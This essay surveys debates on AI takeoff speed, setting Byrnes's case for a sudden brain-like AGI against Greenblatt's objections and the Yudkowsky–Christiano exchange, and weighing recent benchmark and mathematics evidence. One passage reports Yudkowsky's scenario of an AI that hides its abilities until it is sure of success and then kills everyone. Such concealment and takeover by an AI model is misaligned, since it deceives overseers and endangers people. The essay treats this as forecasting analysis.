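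This shows that such an algorithm is possible, but not that the last steps toward it would be easy. One commenter on the post points out that evolution works by small changes, each of which has to be useful. The brain might depend on 20 separate innovations, each hard to find, and an AI with only some of them might be an expensive or mediocre AGI. Another commenter replies that people copying a finished design may not follow the order in which it evolved. Someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed the original from cruder engines.

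Byrnes replies that an incomplete brain-like AI would be worse than existing LLMs, so it wouldn't count as impressive. This preserves his claim that the final stretch would be short, but partly by measuring it from a late starting point. The better LLMs get, the closer a new paradigm has to be to completion before anyone finds it impressive.

Another objection is that if such a powerful algorithm existed, somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes concedes that long-neglected breakthroughs with great profit potential are rare, but lists a few, including wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin. He also cites the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He argues that the answer to such a hard problem need not be complicated, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a lot of work to discover.

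LLMs might also find the missing idea themselves. Byrnes expected them to remain helpful research tools, like search engines and programming software, and wasn't sure it would matter if they did find the new paradigm. It would matter for the "starting high" argument, because LLMs that could make that discovery would already be very capable, and the new system would start less far ahead of existing AI.

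### Could language models get there first?

Much of the argument depends on the premise that LLMs won't reach superintelligence, which Byrnes says he won't defend in the post. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagrees in the comments. If AGI arrives before 2035, he thinks there is around a 65% chance that LLMs will have been the main route to it, but perhaps only a 30% chance for superintelligence. He describes both numbers as rough.

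Greenblatt also doubts that the two paradigms would stay separate. He thinks developers could get useful results sooner by combining an early brain-like algorithm with an LLM, or by training it to imitate people more than human brains do. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder learning. In his example, Alice hears Bob say something she doesn't understand and asks what he means. A module in her brain that made her repeat his words would get in the way. Greenblatt answers that LLMs already do more than repeat phrases in the same context, and that developers only need to find some way to use the data.

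In an interview in early 2026, Byrnes said he had been wrong to talk of LLMs reaching a plateau, since chess programs, for instance, keep getting better at chess. If he had been forced to guess beforehand, he would probably have been surprised by how capable LLMs had become. But he still thinks they can't keep building new concepts on top of each other for years, as human civilization has. In his view, that requires a system to keep changing its weights (the numbers it learns in training) without going wrong. He accepted that LLMs could solve practically any new mathematics Olympiad problem, but attributed this to the tens of thousands of published problems and solutions in their training data.

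### What would slow the new paradigm down?

Even if Byrnes is right about the brain and about LLMs, progress could be gradual. People who expect a smooth transition say that developers will have used up any easy source of improvement before they reach human level, much as AI Impacts says about hardware. Byrnes answers that this can't be true of every ingredient. For progress to be gradual, something would have to be scarce enough to keep the new AI below superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of research, yet still allow it to be impressive, and he can't think what that would be. He adds that once people roughly understand the brain, they will have 100,000 neuroscience papers to consult if they get stuck.

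Greenblatt expects new abilities to appear first at massive scale, because early versions of an algorithm use computing power inefficiently. The first brain-like system to match top experts might need 1,000 times as much computing as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and removing that inefficiency would take time. He expects someone with a large computing cluster to have a system that can automate large parts of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. He also points out that modern LLMs took many years to develop, even though a 30-page guide could explain their core.

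Byrnes and Greenblatt both cite AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. Byrnes says it took a lot of work to get this kind of program to the level of a skilled human, and very little more to make it far better than any human. Greenblatt estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power raised AlphaZero's ability in Go by two to four standard deviations, measured against the range of human players. Rising about 5.5 standard deviations, from skilled to strongly superhuman, would then take 30 to 300 times as much computing power. For AI in general, he expects only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase once systems match the best humans. At that rate, the same rise would take about 4.6 tenfold increases (5.5 / 1.2), or nearly 40,000 times as much computing power.

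If computing power is already plentiful, even a 300-fold increase might not take long. One commenter puts the computing in a human lifetime at perhaps 3 × 10^23 basic operations, which cost about $200,000 in 2025. Someone who could get human-level ability for that price could probably find $60 million for a run 300 times larger. A factor of 40,000 would bring the cost to $8 billion, which even a very large company would have some trouble raising. Another commenter doubts that a chip or two could imitate a brain at all, because brains have so many long-distance connections and chips are slow at moving data.

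Byrnes returned to efficiency in February 2026, in an essay on how LLM algorithms have improved. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July, he says the usual story of many small improvements adding up over the years is somewhat misleading. To the extent that it is true, he attributes it to LLMs' dependence on data and computing power, which he doesn't expect brain-like AGI to share. He stands by the original post. His argument weakens the history of LLMs as a precedent, but it doesn't affect Greenblatt's estimate from Go, which comes from the kind of system Byrnes considers the better analogy.

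Greenblatt gives about a 3% chance to the extreme version of this scenario, in which a small team with fewer than 32 high-end AI chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a paradigm shift or burst of algorithmic progress will deliver at least two years' worth of overall AI progress. He thinks people in AI safety tend to underrate this possibility. A two-year jump would fall well short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but because AI is improving so fast, Greenblatt equates such a jump with about 400 times as much effective computing power.

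## Would a weaker version come first? Yudkowsky, Christiano and the AI record

Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree about how long the weak versions of a new kind of AI would last. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano had already argued about the broader question of whether weaker versions of AGI would change the world before a very powerful one arrived.

Christiano gave his side in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. In September 2021, Yudkowsky went through the essay section by section in an online chat, and they then debated it over several days. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, presents Christiano as the successor to the economist Robin Hanson, who had defended gradual change against Yudkowsky in 2008. But Christiano is a gradualist only by comparison, since he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

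### Christiano's case and his test

Christiano's argument has three steps:

1. Before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI would have almost as large an effect on economic growth and military power.
3. Because it would be so valuable, somebody will build it as soon as it pays.

The third step depends on investors. Suppose a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world. Christiano thinks it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to spend half as much six months earlier on an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and then collect enormous profits for those six months. If he is right, the first AGI will be barely worth building, so it can't start very high.

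He also proposed a test that counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output currently grows just under 3% a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year. If output grew by 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% in successive years, it would rise 2.2-fold, and the takeoff would count as slow even if output then doubled in a single year. If growth stayed at 3% until the year in which output doubled, the four years before would have added only 13%, and the takeoff would count as fast.

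AI Impacts notes that Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries and "moderate" for one lasting months or years, so many takeoffs that Christiano calls slow would be moderate by Bostrom's definition.

Yudkowsky expected the world to fail the test, but partly for reasons unrelated to a high start. In his main scenario, the economy grows at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone within seconds. He thought regulation would keep weaker AI from showing up in the growth figures. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, for example, and most of the delay comes from getting permission to sell it. He also thought that an AI with hostile aims would hide its abilities until it was sure it would succeed. Output could therefore jump even if the technology had improved smoothly, so a failed test wouldn't show that AGI had started high.

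### Most of the ideas, little of the effect

Yudkowsky's main objection is to the second step. An earlier system might contain 19 of the 20 ideas needed for a powerful AI without having 95% of the effect, or even 10%. He accepted that historians will always be able to find some precursor, but it might be one that existed only an hour earlier, or one that nobody cared about.

This seems logically right, but Christiano said he had no strong view about what share of the technology an earlier system would contain. He claimed that whatever the dangerous AI can do, earlier systems will have done practically the same thing, only less well. On his view, if one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, then years earlier another could have done it in a month. Yudkowsky's examples therefore count against Christiano only if the earlier versions performed far worse on something people cared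 about.

In a nuclear reactor, each neutron leads on average to k new ones, so after n generations the number of neutrons has changed by a factor of k^n. Over 10,000 generations, the number falls to about 1/22,000 of its starting value if k = 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k = 1.001. Yudkowsky thinks AI that improves itself could have a threshold like the one at k = 1. But the Chicago reactor that first crossed that threshold in 1942 ran at only about half a watt, so it started low on useful power.

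Christiano answers that AI will speed up AI research gradually. At some point, people and AI together will make progress twice as fast as people would alone. The next doubling of speed might take six months and the one after that three. If the intervals kept halving, they would all fit into a year (6 + 3 + 1.5 + ... = 12 months), so even gradual progress could become very fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, also by Alexander, describes an early model of this kind by Tom Davidson. In the model, AI takes about three years to go from being able to do 20% of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, without a sudden jump.

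Yudkowsky points out that the Wright brothers' prototypes before the Wright Flyer didn't fly at all, rather than flying 80% slower. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecaster who joined the debate, replied that the first flight hardly affected the travel industry, and that aircraft mattered only after decades of investment. She thought Yudkowsky was using the Flyer to stand for the arrival of AGI, which hasn't happened yet, while Christiano was using it to stand for something like AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that helped start the boom in neural networks. On Christiano's view, as she understood it, we are now living through the decades of improvement.

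A year before Bitcoin appeared, no cryptocurrency had 95% of its ideas and 10% of its transactions. Bitcoin is therefore a good example of an invention without a successful precursor. But it did not start high, because it began as a hobby for a few enthusiasts and took years to become valuable.

**AlphaGo**, the Google DeepMind program that beat a top Go professional in 2016, is probably Yudkowsky's best example from AI. He thought it contained little new AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. Christiano agreed that it was a jump of perhaps a few years' progress, but attributed it to increased spending. Individual programmers had written many of the best earlier programs, and then a large laboratory took up the problem.

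### Spending and secrets

Christiano expects jumps like AlphaGo's to shrink as more money goes into AI. If an industry has already spent trillions of dollars on research, a small team is unlikely to find a large improvement that everyone else has missed. He said that within a few years, he would be very surprised if a single clever idea helped as much as quadrupling computing power.

Christiano acknowledged that the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models, was evidence against his view. By his reading of the 2017 paper that introduced it, the transformer matched earlier systems with about 100 times less computing power when translating English into German, and about 10 times less for English into French. Yudkowsky expected more improvements that big, and thought AGI would need at least one more major insight, perhaps as many as four. The most likely example of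 such an improvement since then is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found a one-off jump when they arrived, but measured it in performance rather than in computing power saved.

Yudkowsky doubted that heavy spending would cover every promising path. He said that Christiano's world contains no "secrets", the investor Peter Thiel's term for useful facts that somebody could discover but hardly anyone has. For Christiano to be right, investors must know roughly which path leads to AGI, so that nobody can spend a billion dollars on it before someone else has spent a hundred million. Yudkowsky thinks major inventions often come from places where few people are looking. When DeepMind built AlphaGo, many companies were investing in better software, but no similar team was building anything like it.

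### Chimpanzees and humans

Both men thought the comparison with human evolution was important. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but far less than 10% of the human effect on the world. About seven million years separate humans from chimpanzees, out of roughly 500 million years of animal evolution. Alexander calculates that the same share of AI's history, which began in the mid-1950s, is about one year. He calls the comparison very forced, but a year between chimp-level and human-level AI would fail Christiano's test.

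Christiano's explanation is that evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving as chimpanzees, not for doing science or building machines, so it could leave large, easy improvements in other abilities untouched. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales shoot up overnight, but only because it had overlooked something obvious. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so they should find such improvements early.

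Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because evolution's different goal shows only that AI might develop more smoothly, not that it will. He noted that the same brain that evolved for chipping stone axes and outwitting other humans could also design nuclear plants. He concluded that a small change in a mind's design can unlock a huge range of abilities at once, whether the change comes from evolution or from engineers. Someone replying to *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals)*, a question on an online forum about AI alignment, accepted that such changes probably existed and asked whether AI developers would overlook them.

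That question seems better than the analogy itself. Carl Shulman, Sandberg's co-author on the software-limited singularity, also doubted that the human case involved a fundamental new algorithm. He thought bigger brains and stronger selection for thought, communication and culture could explain it. If so, humans are evidence that general ability can have enormous effects, but only weak evidence that it starts high.

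### Codex

The clearest exchange was about Codex, a model OpenAI had just released that turns written instructions into computer code. Yudkowsky said it had "suddenly popped into existence one day at a surprisingly high base level". Christiano asked why Yudkowsky thought the level was high, saying that these models improve steadily as developers make them bigger and that the first demonstration was almost useless.

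Yudkowsky answered that the next-best coding assistant hadn't been useful. Christiano agreed, and said Codex still wasn't useful either. Yudkowsky doubted that the earlier assistant could have written a simple asteroid-shooting game, even in a demonstration rigged in its favor. Christiano readily agreed that Codex was a radically better demonstration. Both men accepted that there had been a leap, but they disagreed about whether it mattered.

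Christiano argued that the size of a jump depends mostly on when developers build the first version. If they build it before the point where it would be a very big deal, people see a weak product gradually become important, but if they build it later, it starts high. He thought the first version seemed to come somewhat before that point. A new ability can appear suddenly and still do little, so the "starting high" argument also depends mainly on whether anything keeps developers from building the ability while it is weak.

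Christiano was also willing to make more specific predictions than Yudkowsky. He expected Codex's value to reach some starting level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leaped ahead in two and programmers everywhere adopted it. Christiano complained that someone who predicts so little in advance shouldn't claim that events have proved him right.

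Coding tools have since gone from weak demonstrations to writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. They improved through a long series of products, each useful for somewhat more than the last, much as Christiano expected. But he underestimated the pace. Ten million dollars doubling every year for five years is $320 million, and coding tools now earn far more than that.

### From zero to one

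Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, offered a nearly pure version of the "starting high" argument. He argued that every invention involves a jump from not having it to having it, and that the jump usually matters little because the invention itself matters little. Inventing AGI would have a much larger effect than inventing Microsoft Word because AGI itself would matter much more. Bensinger saw no reason to think that we could learn much about the size of that effect from the history of bridges and steamships.

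The comparison with Word supports his case less than it seems to, because people were already using other word processors when Word appeared. Its arrival made a much smaller difference than its later importance would suggest. Cotra made the related point that the historical cases are meant to show how technologies begin, not how important they eventually become. Bensinger replied that the quality of a first version depends on the physical nature of the technology.

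Shulman objected that Bensinger's scenario needs a "separate, additional miracle". Shulman already expects AI to speed up AI research enormously, and Bensinger's scenario adds a huge jump at exactly the same time, from a single algorithm with no cruder predecessors. Thousands or millions of people contribute to technology, including computer science, so single ideas rarely account for that much progress. Shulman therefore thinks this extra requirement makes the scenario much less likely.

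Bensinger answered that AGI and an intelligence explosion are a single event. He argued that AGI can reason about the physical world in general, which includes doing AI research, so an intelligence explosion follows from it. This explains why the two would come together, but not why general reasoning should arrive in one step.

Bensinger thought it would do so even if developers reached AGI by enlarging existing models, because at some point a system would become able to reason about messy physical environments "at all". Another participant suggested that GPT-3, the 2020 language model, or a self-driving Tesla already did this, though badly. Bensinger disagreed. It is now hard to say that AI can't reason about such environments at all, and no single release marked the change. He could reply that today's systems still lack the kind of reasoning he meant, but the more they can do without it,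 the less necessary it seems for a large effect on the world.

### How big are recent jumps?

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI (*The Epoch Brief*, November 11). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had held the previous record of 169. In September, Epoch AI had put the trend at about 14 points a year, so the five-point gain equaled about four months of progress, before subtracting the time since the last record. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that OpenAI's newer model roughly tied it. Christiano would expect this in a crowded field.

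A test closer to economic value shows a bigger step. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reports 2.5% for the best system. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports about 21% for both GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

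The size of the last step depends on the trend. Suppose the 21% systems appeared m months after the index did. On a straight line, the score had risen 18.5 points in m months, so the last 20.3 points equal about 1.1m months of progress. On an exponential trend, they equal

m × ln(41.3/21) / ln(21/2.5) ≈ 0.32m months.

The first and last results are only about 13 months apart, so m can't be more than 13. The step therefore equals at most about 14 months of progress on a straight line, or four on an exponential. As before, these figures don't subtract the time between releases. With m = 10, Fable 5.2 would be eight months ahead of the straight line and almost exactly on the exponential. Two earlier points are too few to show which trend is right. On either trend, the step is far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, though a freelancer might reasonably care more that the share of projects AI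 could do had nearly doubled.

The record in mathematics is better for Yudkowsky. In 2021, he suggested that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis before AI greatly accelerated economic growth would fit his view better than Christiano's. Christiano gave a one-in-three chance that an automated proof would come before world economic growth reached a sustained 7% a year. Yudkowsky put the chance of a proof before the end of the world at roughly 40% to 65%, depending on how soon the end came, and he doubted that growth would speed up much before then.

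Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, announced a proof on November 20, 2026. It ran to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. World economic growth is still far below 7%. If we count this as an automated proof, despite Alpöge's part in it, the outcome is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view, because he had given it between 1.2 and 2 times Christiano's probability. Christiano also said at the time that such a proof wouldn't surprise him much. The proof had a recent precursor too, since in September OpenAI had released an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

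### Models the public hasn't seen

All these scores are for models that companies chose to show to outsiders. Suppose a company's successive internal models score 100, 110, 120 and 130, and it releases only the first and last. Its engineers see three steps of 10 points, while outsiders see a single step of 30. If it released only the last model, that model would appear to start high despite its three precursors.

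The gap between internal and public models already mattered in the Codex exchange. Yudkowsky specified that he was comparing Codex with the last coding assistant anybody had released, not with earlier prototypes inside OpenAI. Christiano expected the size of public steps to depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release. He also thought surprises from big private projects were becoming rarer.

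That last expectation now looks doubtful. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff are debating whether to keep future models internal. If the companies do, progress that looks gradual to a few thousand employees could look sudden to governments and everyone else. Outsiders would lose much of the warning that gradual progress is supposed to give, though this wouldn't be a high start in AI Impacts' sense.

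### A paradigm nobody has found

The record since 2021 mostly covers one family of technology, neural networks trained on enormous amounts of data. Yudkowsky never denied that these could improve steadily and do useful things. He thought the dangerous system might be a strange prototype from outside the projects that receive most of the money. Smooth progress in language models is therefore weak evidence against him, and even weaker evidence against Byrnes's prediction of a new paradigm.

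Christiano answers that a new approach usually begins worse than the old one, and that in important fields people notice it and invest heavily before it catches up. His examples are solar power, digital computers and deep learning. Forecasters can then track the performance of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. This works only if the new approach stays behind long enough for people to see it coming. Christiano thinks it will, because the stakes are so high and so many people are looking. On Byrnes's estimates, there may be almost no progress to track before the new approach overtakes the old one.
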